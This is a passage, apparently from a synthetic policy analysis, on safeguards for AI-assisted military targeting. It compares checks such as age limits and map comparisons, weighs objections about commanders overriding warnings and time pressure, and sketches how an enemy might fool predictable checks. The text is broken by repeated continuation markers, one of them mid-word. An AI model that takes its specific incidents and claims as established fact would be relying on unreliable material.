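| 30-day age limit, all sites | Shows it and forces a new check | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings at Minab | 33 |
| Public-map check | Shows it and may fill it | The Minab school was on Google Maps | None |
| Looks to rule targets out | Fills it before approval | Calculation | 30 |
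| Random looks | Fills some and measures others | Policing simulations | 20 |
| Red team | Shows it | Commanders' opinions | Only those it requests |
| Approver's allowance | Fills it on request | None directly | 10 |

### Which objections hold up

CNN's reporting on Minab and the MIT experiments support the objection that people override warnings. This weakens the case for adding more alerts and strengthens the case for blocks that require a signature, and for checks like the map comparison that flag a few targets for a stated reason.

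Time pressure is real when troops are in danger, as in Barisha, and none of these safeguards would have helped much there. It is a weaker objection for a fixed building in a planned campaign, where staff can run most of the checks days ahead. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that commanders can use the time that software saves either to act faster or to review plans for longer. They also warn that leaders who see that the software works may cut the people and time available for judgement. The cuts to civilian-protection staff before the Iran war were made for other reasons, but they left fewer people to use any time that Maven saved.

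Enke's results suggest that a 40-page log might distract an approver and that a two-line summary might help, but this evidence is indirect, since nobody has published a test with officers. Until someone does, the sensible design is to put a summary in the package and make the full record available to the lawyer or the red team.

An enemy could plausibly exploit a predictable check, though nothing in the public accounts of Minab, Barisha or Kabul suggests that one did. A crew that knows drones look for patients at noon could move its launcher into a clinic's yard at one o'clock, or stage a queue at the door for the camera. An enemy could also hide a site from sensors until its record expired and the block took effect. Varying the hours of the looks and scheduling some at random would make this harder, and the exception to the age limit would let a commander act on other evidence. Faking a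 week of patients arriving at different times of day is also harder than faking a public map.
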